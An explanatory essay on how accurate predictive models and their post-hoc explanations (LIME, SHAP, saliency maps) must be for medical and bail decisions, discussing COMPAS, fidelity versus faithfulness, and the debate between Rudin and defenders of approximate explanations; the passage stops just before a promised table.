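# How accurate a model or its explanation must be: acceptable error in medicine and criminal justice

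## What an error rate measures in a prediction and in an explanation

Hospitals and courts use statistical models to estimate things nobody can yet observe, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a defendant will be arrested again after release. A model takes in facts about a person and returns a score or a yes-or-no answer. Many of these models are black boxes, which means people cannot follow how they work, either because they are too complex or their owners keep them secret. Developers therefore often supply an explanation with the prediction, and researchers disagree about how accurate each must be before a doctor or a judge should act on it.

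*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a model that predicts a patient has the flu. The doctor also gets a short list of reasons: sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The patient may not have the flu, and the list may also be wrong if the model based its prediction on something else in the patient's record.

A judge with a score from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is in a similar position. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes COMPAS as a proprietary model that the US justice system uses widely for parole and bail decisions, and that needs more than 130 facts about each person. It ranks each person from 1 to 10 against other offenders. In the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), 1 to 4 is low risk,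 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

Rudin holds that nobody can trust an explanation that is wrong one time in ten, while others reply that an approximate explanation is still useful. For predictions, some people want a machine to make almost no errors. Others ask only that it do better than current practice, or would set the limit by how much harm each kind of error does. Another view is that errors are acceptable if people can catch them.

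These views are hard to compare because "accuracy" can mean three things. It can mean that the prediction is correct, e.g. a patient predicted to have the flu does have it. It can mean that an explanation model gives the same output as the black box, which researchers call fidelity. Or it can mean that the explanation correctly identifies what the black box used to make its prediction, which is faithfulness.

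### Errors in a prediction

The sensitivity of a medical test is the share of ill people who get a positive result, and its specificity is the share of healthy people who get a negative one. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, so a test with 95% specificity has a 5% false positive rate. The same measures apply to COMPAS, with "arrested again" in place of "ill" and "high risk" in place of "positive".

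A patient with a positive result wants a different number, the share of positive results that are correct. This is the positive predictive value, and people easily confuse it with sensitivity. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which is positive for about 86% of patients with the cancer. That figure describes only men who have the cancer, and most men who take a screening test do not, so a positive result does not mean that a man almost certainly has it.

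To calculate the share of positive results that are right from a test's sensitivity and specificity, we need the base rate, which is how common the disease is among the people who take the test (doctors call it prevalence). Suppose that 10,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that 1% of them are ill. Then 100 people are ill, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 5% also test positive, which is 495 people. So only 90 of the 585 positive results are right, about 15%. A negative result is much more reliable, since only 10 of the 9,415 people who get one are ill.

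The 15% depends as much on the rarity of the disease as on the test. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Its positive results are correct 82% of the time when half the people tested are ill, but only 19% of the time when 5% are ill. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, sensitivity and specificity stay roughly the same from one population to another, while the predictive values change with the base rate. A test can therefore be good enough for a specialist clinic, where many patients have the disease, but a poor choice for screening the general public.

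Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are right, is a bad guide when the disease is rare. In the example above, the test correctly classifies 9,495 people out of 10,000, or 95%. A rule that labels everyone healthy correctly classifies 9,900, or 99%, but finds no one who is ill. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026) warn in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* that training on data in which a disease is uncommon can bias a model towards the majority class, and so towards this rule.

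Many tests and models also produce a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the score counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more ill people but raises more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse. The table below uses the same 10,000 people. The first and third rows show what two other cut-offs for the same test might give, using invented but realistic figures.

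| Rule | Ill people found | Ill people missed | Healthy people with a positive result | Share of positives that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off (sensitivity 98%, specificity 80%) | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 5% | 80% |
| Original cut-off (90%, 95%) | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% | 95% |
| High cut-off (60%, 99%) | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% | 98.6% |
| Label everyone healthy | 0 | 100 | 0 | no positives | 99% |

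Overall accuracy goes up with every row, and so does the number of ill people the test misses. Which row is best depends on how harmful a missed illness is compared with a false alarm.

Some real cut-offs are more extreme than any of these. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* cites a test that, at one cut-off, had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%, so 84 of every 100 healthy people would get a positive result. High sensitivity alone is therefore no evidence that a test is good. *Refining Measures for Assessing Problematic/Addictive Digital Gaming Use* points out that a measure which nearly always detects a disorder, but also nearly always mislabels normal people, is not much different from calling everyone abnormal.

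A predicted risk can also be too high or too low. If a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a disease, about 200 of them should turn out to have it. A model is well calibrated if its predictions match the actual rates in this way at every level of risk. Discrimination is a separate measure of whether ill people tend to get higher scores than healthy ones. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends that evaluators look mainly at calibration, discrimination and clinical utility, which is whether the model leads to better decisions on average. A model can rank patients well but overestimate everyone's risk, and doctors who rely on it will then treat too many people.

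A COMPAS score ranks a person's risk against a comparison group and doesn't give a probability of arrest. According to the guide, a score of 4 means that 60% of the group looks riskier than this person and 30% looks less risky. Each agency selects its own comparison group, so the same answers could produce a different score at another agency.

### How post-hoc explanations work

An interpretable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, needs no separate explanation because a person can follow how it reaches each output. A black box needs a post-hoc explanation, which is produced afterwards by a separate method. One such method is to train a simple model to reproduce the black box's outputs on many cases. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) fitted decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions,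 to the outputs of language models. The trees showed gender bias in how the models treated occupations.

Other methods explain one prediction at a time. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, takes a case, such as the flu patient, and makes many altered copies by removing features at random. It runs the black box on each copy and fits a simple weighted sum of a few features to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The doctor sees those features and their weights.

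LIME has to balance closeness to the black box against simplicity. A sum with a hundred features could follow the black box more closely than a sum with three, but no doctor could take it in. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local fidelity, which is agreement with the black box on cases similar to the one being explained. They concede that if the black box behaves irregularly even among similar cases, there may be no faithful explanation of this simple form.

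Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which also gives each feature a score but requires the scores to add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. If the model gives patients a 10% chance of flu on average and gives this patient 70%, the scores might be +45 points for sneezing, +25 for headache and −10 for the absence of fatigue. To score sneezing, SHAP adds the patient's features one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes when sneezing is added. That change can depend on which features were added earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. An exact calculation must cover every combination of features, over a million for 20 features, so in practice software estimates the scores. Some estimation methods assume that the features are independent, which symptoms often are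 not.

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated how much the score for a label such as "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly, and drew a map of the most influential pixels. Mamun and colleagues describe how radiology researchers now use such maps on medical scans. Rudin objects that a map shows which part of the image influences the network's output but not how the network uses that part. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog.

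These methods can show that a model with a low error rate relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier that sorted online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, and it was right on 94% of posts outside its training data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The 94% figure was correct for the posts tested, but it applies only to posts where such words happen to be linked to one group in the same way.

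### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is easy to measure. Ozaki and colleagues define it as the share of cases on which the explanation and the black box give the same answer. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) discusses it alongside accuracy. Accuracy is calculated the same way, but it compares a model's answers with the truth instead of with the black box's answers, which may be wrong.

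An explanation model can therefore have high fidelity and still predict real outcomes poorly. Suppose a black box gives yes-or-no answers and is right about 80 of 100 patients, and an explanation model agrees with it on 90. The explanation model is right about 90 patients if the black box was wrong about all ten on whom they disagree, but about only 70 if the black box was right about all ten. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found something like the worse case in practice. Several simple models with high fidelity to a neural network predicted less well than simple models trained directly on the data.

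Agreement between an explanation and a model also depends on which cases one counts. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) give the example of an animal-recognition model, where an explanation that ignores marsupials might match the model well in North America and badly in Australia. They conclude that evaluators may need to repeat the measurement in each new setting, for the same reason that a doctor needs to know the local base rate.

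Faithfulness is harder to establish, because it concerns how the black box reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Rudin shows how an explanation can match most of a model's predictions without being faithful. Most models that predict rearrest do not use race, but they use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation model could therefore reproduce most of the predictions with the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. Its fidelity would be fairly high, but it would give a judge or a defendant a false account of how the original model made its predictions.

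The best-known criticism of COMPAS came from the US news organisation ProPublica. According to Guidotti and colleagues' summary, ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. This is a comparison of false positive rates, which anyone with the scores and the later arrest records can check without knowing the formula. ProPublica also claimed that COMPAS depended on race, based on a simple model it had fitted to the scores. Rudin argues that this second claim does not follow, since COMPAS may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. The claim about race needs a faithful explanation of how COMPAS produces its scores, and a model fitted to those scores isn't guaranteed to provide one.

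A judge cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a rearrest prediction may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

Researchers have proposed several tests to fill the gap. A common one deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. But *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) objects that existing tests of written explanations examine only the model's outputs, so they measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. *Surrogate Fidelity*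 (2026), which studies the use of one language model to explain another, supports this concern, since two models could make the same predictions even if different parts of the input mattered to each. The tests can also give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that many authors use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" loosely. But a percentage attached to an explanation model is usually a fidelity score, because explanation models are commonly evaluated by comparing their outputs with the black box's, according to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025). Rudin's figure of one time in ten, for example, refers to an explanation model that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases.

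## The view that an explanation wrong one time in ten cannot be trusted

Rudin wants hospitals and courts to use interpretable models instead of black boxes. Her case against keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards runs as follows:

1. If an explanation model matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation model on its own and would not need the black box.
2. So any explanation model that people use alongside a black box must differ from it in some cases.
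3. An explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.
4. The doctor or judge does not know which explanations are wrong.
5. So they cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

Suppose a judge decides 20 bail cases with the help of explanations that are wrong one time in ten. On average, two of the 20 explanations will be wrong, and if the judge can't tell them from the other 18, there is reason to doubt them all. Defenders of approximate explanations reply that an explanation can be useful without being right every time. The argument also relies on a 10% figure that counts only cases in which the explanation model and the original model give different outputs. An explanation can give the wrong reasons even when the outputs match, and this should worry the judge more.

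### Visible disagreement and hidden reasons

A doctor can find out where the two models disagree. The explanation model also makes predictions, so software can run both models on the same patient and compare the results. If the black box predicts flu and the explanation model doesn't, the software can show a warning or leave the explanation out. The doctor then gets no explanation for one patient in ten, but knows that the outputs match for the other nine. This works even for a secret model like COMPAS, because the judge already has the defendant's score and only needs to compare it with the explanation model's output.

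The comparison can't show whether the models agree for the same reasons. Suppose an explanation model matches the black box on 9,000 of 10,000 patients, but for 3,000 of those 9,000 it names symptoms that the black box did not use. Its fidelity is 90%, but only 60% of its explanations are right. The 10% in Rudin's argument is therefore a minimum, and the real share of wrong explanations could be much higher. Rudin considers this the more important problem.

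SHAP scores always add up to the black box's prediction, so a doctor would never see a mismatch between the explanation and the prediction. The scores can still mislead the doctor about which symptoms mattered.

The dispute over ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS is about the hidden reasons for COMPAS's scores. ProPublica approximated the scores with a simple linear model, in which each fact about a person adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The model gave weight to race even after accounting for age and criminal history, but Rudin points out that COMPAS itself does not seem to be linear.

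A linear model can give weight to race even when the risk score does not. For example, suppose a score depends only on age, and there are 100 defendants at each of three ages. The score is high for 20-year-olds and then drops sharply, so a straight line cannot fit it.

| Age | Actual score | Score from the best straight line | Error of the line | Share of defendants who are black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
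| 20 | 8 | 7 | 1 too low | 60% |
| 30 | 2 | 4 | 2 too high | 40% |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 1 too low | 40% |

The line is too low for the 20-year-olds, who are more often black than the other defendants, and too high for the 30-year-olds. If we add race to the linear model, the best fit gives black defendants about 0.3 extra points, because this makes up for part of the line's error. A reader of the linear model would conclude that the score penalises black defendants for their race, although the score uses only age.

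Rudin says only that COMPAS may ignore race, and fitting more models to the same scores cannot settle the question. A more direct test would be to change one fact about a person and see whether the output changes. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, prove that this can expose a hidden feature. If the model gives different outputs for two people who differ only in race, then race affects the output, even if the explanation leaves it out.

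To use the test, an auditor must be able to run the model on chosen inputs, and Rudin notes that outsiders may not have that access to a proprietary model. The test would also miss a model that used postcode as a stand-in for race, because the output would stay the same when only the recorded race changed.

### An experiment with misleading explanations

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether people would trust a bad model if they saw a good-looking explanation of it. They recruited 47 law students who all had at least some familiarity with how judges decide on bail. The students first marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should and should not use. Race and gender were the clear choices to leave out. The facts they most wanted the model to use were earlier spells in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

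The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students wanted. They trained it on records of about 32,000 defendants who had been out on bail, and it correctly predicted 83% of outcomes in cases outside its training data. The model was a set of readable rules so that some students could see the model itself, while the others saw only an explanation of it.

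Each of the 41 students in the main experiment saw either the model itself or one of three high-fidelity explanations of it, assigned at random. They were asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
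| Explanation with all four facts | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation with only the facts students wanted | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

The underlying model was the same in every row. Students mostly rejected it if they saw race and gender in the rules and mostly accepted it if they did not, even though the researchers had told them beforehand that the explanations showed only correlations.

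Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large for a few unusual answers to explain. It is harder to know how often this happens outside the laboratory, because Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately searched for misleading explanations, which a developer who runs LIME in good faith does not do. But a company that wants to sell a model has a motive to choose the most reassuring explanation, and these results suggest it would have several to choose from.

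The experiment also shows that a stricter fidelity requirement would not solve Rudin's problem. The explanation that misled the most people had 98.2% fidelity, enough to pass a 90% or 95% requirement. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even 100% is not enough. In their proof, two facts about each person always have the same value. The black box uses the one that people object to and the explanation uses the other, so their outputs never differ but the explanation is still misleading. Two facts rarely match exactly in real data, but race often correlates with other facts in a defendant's record closely enough that an explanation can leave it out and lose little fidelity.

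Giving people more than one explanation may help. The researchers let six other students explore the model through several explanations, including ones that showed how it treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted it, which is close to the result for students who saw the model itself. However, six people are too few to rely on.

### What an average fidelity can hide

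A fidelity of 90% is an average, and it may be far lower for the group that a particular patient or defendant belongs to. Suppose an explanation model disagrees with the black box on 1,000 of 10,000 people, all of them in a minority group of 1,200. The explanation model then matches the black box for everyone outside that group but for only 200 people, or 17%, within it. An explanation given to a member of the group is therefore wrong about five times in six.

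Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such gaps in four real datasets, on income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For each dataset they trained two black boxes, a neural network and a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), and explained them with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of simple model that imitate the whole black box. They then compared average fidelity with fidelity for each sex or racial group.

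The largest gap was in the bar exam data, which had five racial groups. When LIME explained the neural network, fidelity for the worst-served group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. If the average were 90%, that group's fidelity would be about 69%. In the income data, the largest gap was 6.9 points.

The gaps were much smaller in the two data sets closest to medicine and criminal justice. With LIME and the neural network, the worst-served group was 0.8 points below average in the intensive care data and 0.9 points below in the reoffending data. So the worry that one's own group is different, as in the 17% example, can be justified, but these two data sets give no sign that it usually is.

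A small gap in fidelity between groups can accompany a larger gap in the cases that matter most. Most intensive care patients survive, so an explanation model can match the black box on nearly everyone and still do badly on the few who the black box predicts will die. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore also measured how well the explanation model's scores separated those few from the rest. On this measure, one simple decision tree did 8.1 points worse for one sex than for the other, although its fidelity differed by only 1.2 points.

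The researchers also found that SHAP had no gaps in fidelity between groups when it used every feature, but gaps appeared when they limited it to a few, and a busy doctor is more likely to want the shorter explanation. The minority group did not always get the worst explanations, so a hospital has to measure fidelity for each group rather than guess which patients to check. Retraining the explanation models with more weight on difficult cases or smaller groups reduced some gaps and left others unchanged.

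### Whether a poor explanation discredits the black box

The weakest part of Rudin's argument is its last step, from distrust of the explanation to distrust of the black box. A hospital can compare a black box's predictions with what later happened to its patients without any explanation. If the model was right about 950 of 1,000 patients, poor explanations would not change that result.

Two papers on medical AI accept most of what Rudin says about explanations but reject this step. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, argue that a post-hoc explanation gives a doctor "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how the black box works. They add that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation. After a mistake, an investigator who relies on the explanation may look for the cause in the wrong place, because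 the explanation only approximates the function that made the decision.

They conclude that regulators should not require explanations and should instead ask for better evidence that devices work, including clinical trials for at least some of the riskier ones. They compare medical AI to prescription drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, but they prescribe it because they know the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other experts have examined it. In the same way, a doctor could rely on a black box that detects irregular heartbeats if it is more accurate than any interpretable model.

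The comparison with drugs only works if someone has tested the AI devices. Babic and colleagues themselves point out that most had reached the US market by a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Doctors therefore usually lacked the evidence that would justify trusting these devices as much as an approved drug.

They also make an exception that brings them closer to Rudin's view. To allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate, because patients are entitled to know the rules in advance. Bail is arguably closer to this case than to the detection of irregular heartbeats, since a defendant also has a claim to know the grounds for a decision. On that view, the objection to COMPAS is its secrecy, and that objection would remain even if the explanations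 were 99% right.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous testing instead of explanations, on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use.

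Some doctors share the worry about false confidence. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* describes a tool for setting ventilators, whose designers showed physicians several ways to explain its model. One explanation summed up the model as a set of simple rules. The physicians unanimously wanted this summary removed, and one wrote "False security" as the reason. They feared that less experienced staff would learn wrong or unvalidated rules from it. This was a small group's opinion of a design, so it is evidence of what doctors fear, not of how often the rules would have misled anyone.

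Recent reviews suggest that the problem persists. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports that the most common explanation tools in medical AI are SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM (which draws a heat map over an image), and that all three raise concerns about fidelity and stability. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) warns that heat maps can highlight surgical staples, pen marks or traces of a particular scanner. A doctor may not notice the problem if a tumour could plausibly be in the highlighted area. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations against several of these criticisms.

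However, testing can miss problems that an explanation would reveal. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which refers to the type of X-ray machine. Such a network can do well in tests at hospitals that use the machines in the same way, but fail elsewhere. Rudin uses the case to argue for interpretable models, but she concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem. That concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that such explanations cannot be trusted.

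### Whether an interpretable model can replace the black box

If an interpretable model is just as accurate, nobody has to decide how many wrong explanations are acceptable. Rudin claims that this is usually possible when the data are structured, meaning that they come as a table of meaningful facts such as age, blood pressure or number of arrests. Her best-known example is a list of rules for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years:

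- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced this list from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

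share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so the algorithm uses mathematical results to rule out large numbers of them at once. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

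Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of each kind of error on those data. This doesn't show that the rates are good, but if they are similar, the court gains no accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy. A judge can also see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is, and can weigh that separately. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, and many judges may not know this.

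The data behind a COMPAS score are also more likely to contain a typing error, because the score uses 130 or more facts and the list uses three. If clerks enter 1% of facts wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 73% for 130 facts (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and about 3% for three. Not every mistake changes a score. A defendant can also check three facts much more easily than 130.

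The comparison is limited evidence about black boxes in general, because COMPAS is secret but is not a complex machine-learning model. Rudin says that experts designed it, and that its documentation suggests people could follow it if its owner published it. The CORELS result therefore shows that a short public list can do as well as one commercial product, but not that it can do as well as the best model anybody could build.

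Rudin relies on other comparisons for that broader claim. Earlier studies of reoffending found that interpretable models and standard machine-learning methods were about equally accurate for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending. In a 2018 competition to predict who would default on credit, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but interpretable models performed just as well. In Rudin's work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The larger gains came from understanding a model well enough to find and correct mistakes in the data.

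Rudin also offers a theory, which still needs testing, of why this should be common. When an outcome is hard to predict, many different models fit the data almost equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. If the theory is right, simple models should do well at predicting rearrest, which depends on many things that no court file contains. They should do worse where few models fit the data well.

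Medical images are the hardest case for Rudin. She accepts that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has brought major gains there. She points to a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as the head of a sparrow, and is about as accurate as the black box it was based on. But this result doesn't show that the same is possible for tumours, and Babic and colleagues expect a real loss of accuracy if regulators limit developers to simple models for images or genetic data. Lakkaraju and Bastani, who share Rudin's concern about misleading explanations, also write that complex models typically perform better than interpretable ones.

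Rudin's comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, and black boxes have improved a great deal since then. Eshbaugh found in 2025 that simple models predict better if they learn from the data instead of from a neural network, but this result does not settle whether they can match the network.

The answer may well differ between tasks, and one of Rudin's proposals would make it easier to find. She suggests that any organisation introducing a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A stricter version would ban the black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Under either rule, a hospital or court would know how much accuracy it gained by accepting a model it could explain only approximately.

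## The view that an approximate explanation is still worth having

A hospital that chooses a black box must still decide whether to show doctors an explanation that only approximates it. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that such explanations are useful, though they accept that a post-hoc explanation does not reproduce how the black box reached its output. They think it can help a doctor predict how the model will behave, which they call functional understanding. They also argue that it can make the doctor and the model more accurate together and help the doctor justify a decision.

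Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 40% risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and SHAP gives the highest score to the patient's fast heart rate. If the patient has just climbed the stairs, the doctor can guess that the estimate will fall after the patient rests and the doctor measures the heart rate again. To make this guess, the doctor only needs to know that the estimate usually rises and falls with the heart rate.

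Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which post-hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed. They infer that a doctor with this ability has some causal understanding of the model and can better judge how much weight to give its outputs. However, a doctor who can predict a model's output may still not know whether it is right. For example, a doctor might correctly expect a faster heart rate to raise the model's score without knowing whether it should.

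Hatherley and colleagues reject the "silver bullet" thesis that an explanation must make a black box trustworthy by itself. Rudin's objection would be decisive if that thesis were true, but they see explanations as one tool among several, alongside training for doctors and continued monitoring of a system after its introduction.

### False models that still give understanding

Some philosophers defend approximate explanations by comparing them to scientific models, many of which are false. The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. It rests on the assumptions that molecules take up almost no space and do not attract one another. Neither is true, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the answer, and learning the law helps students understand gases better.

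Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that understanding does not require every part of a model to be true. A subway map gets the distances and tunnels wrong, but passengers can use it because the lines, stations and intersections are right. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is, strictly speaking, false.

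Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, applies this argument to LIME. He accepts that LIME's weighted sum works differently from the black box and sometimes gives a different output, but denies that either fact prevents understanding. A sum is simple enough for a person to follow, and its zero weights show which features hardly matter. It also isolates the pattern a person cares about. Someone refused a loan, for example, may want to know whether a slightly higher income would have changed the result.

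Fleisher compares this last benefit to a biological model of why vampire bats share food. The model assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they remove the effects of chance, so biologists can see how sharing helps bats in the long run.

A false model can also mislead people about what they want to know. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that assumed, to save computing time, that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km. The model let nitrogen from farms travel much further, so it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later dropped. Sullivan tests explanations against a standard from the philosophy of science, which allows a model to distort only what makes no difference to the result. An explanation that leaves out a feature with almost no influence would meet this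 standard, but Rudin's example of an explanation that cites race, when the model used age and criminal history, would not.

Sullivan suggests a way to check this for a single prediction. Software removes features that the explanation treats as irrelevant from the black box's input, and the output should stay the same. In symbols,

b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of supposedly irrelevant features,

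where b is the black box and X is everything it knows about the person. If LIME attributes a flu prediction to sneezing and headache alone, the prediction should still be flu without the patient's age, temperature or both. Sullivan knew of no existing experimental test of this kind. LIME and SHAP also fall short of the easier standard of matching the black box's outputs. In one comparison she cites, the best method reached only about 85% agreement.

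The comparison with physics is also weak because physicists know where the gas law fails. Take one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C. In a 24-litre container, the gas law agrees to within 1% with the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size and attraction of molecules. In a half-litre container, the gas law gives a pressure of about 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 39. A physicist knows that high pressure causes this error and would switch to the van der Waals equation.

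A doctor who reads a LIME explanation usually has no rule for telling when the approximation fails. The weighted sum may fit the black box well for one patient and badly for the next, yet the list of symptoms looks equally convincing in both cases. Sullivan argues that the gas law works mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate, while many users of AI explanations know little about machine learning. Páez therefore requires full disclosure of an explanation model's limits. Software could partly meet this requirement by withholding an explanation when LIME's sum fits the altered copies of a case poorly, although a good fit would not prove that the reasons are right.

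Hatherley and colleagues quote Páez in support of their view, but he disagrees with them about functional understanding. He thinks it falls short of what explainable AI should achieve, because people learn which inputs and outputs go together without learning why. He criticizes LIME on the same grounds and prefers simpler models that give people some grasp of how the black box works.

Fleisher also concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features mattered for the same prediction, and that successful uses of such methods may be rare for now. His argument is a good reply to anyone who says that an approximate explanation can never give understanding, but it does not show that a particular explanation of a patient's result does.

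### The comparison with human experts

Human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement. An experienced doctor might recognise pneumonia within seconds and mention the cough and fever only when someone asks why. Hatherley and colleagues point out that people rely on such explanations even though they are often biased and encourage overconfidence, and see no reason to hold software to a higher standard.

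This argument works best when the purpose of an explanation is to justify a decision. A patient's cough, fever and shadow on the X-ray are good reasons to treat for pneumonia, whether or not the doctor noticed them first. A doctor can likewise check whether the symptoms that LIME lists support the diagnosis.

But a good justification can fail to show what would change the decision. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal because it would affect his own role, but says that there is no budget for it. The lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but the manager would still reject it if the money appeared. A defendant would have the same problem if a court attributed a high risk score to missed court dates when something else had caused it, because attending every hearing would not lower the next score.

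A patient can also ask a doctor, but not a list of weights, what would change the diagnosis, and a hospital can hold the doctor responsible for the answer. If experts' explanations are often unreliable, that may be a reason to check experts more carefully instead of accepting the same fault in software.

### Experiments on whether explanations help

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested explanations on 113 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays using a score from an AI model. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the areas that most affected the score. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% for radiologists who saw only the score and 83.8% for those who also saw the heat map.

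Hatherley and colleagues describe this as an improvement over the black box alone, but both groups in the comparison were radiologists with access to the AI's score. The AI by itself reached 82.2%, only 1.6 points below the radiologists with heat maps and above those without them.

The gain from the heat maps came entirely from fewer false alarms, as both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions. The published averages imply that false alarms fell from about 14 to about 10 among the 43 X-rays without a lesion. This reduction is still valuable because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan.

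The same researchers ran a similar experiment at a Siemens factory, where 48 workers checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. The benefit was larger. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% and the share of defects found from 82% to 93%.

The table below shows how often people in each group accepted the AI's output, based on figures from Senoner and colleagues. If an explanation helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones, the gap in the last column should grow.

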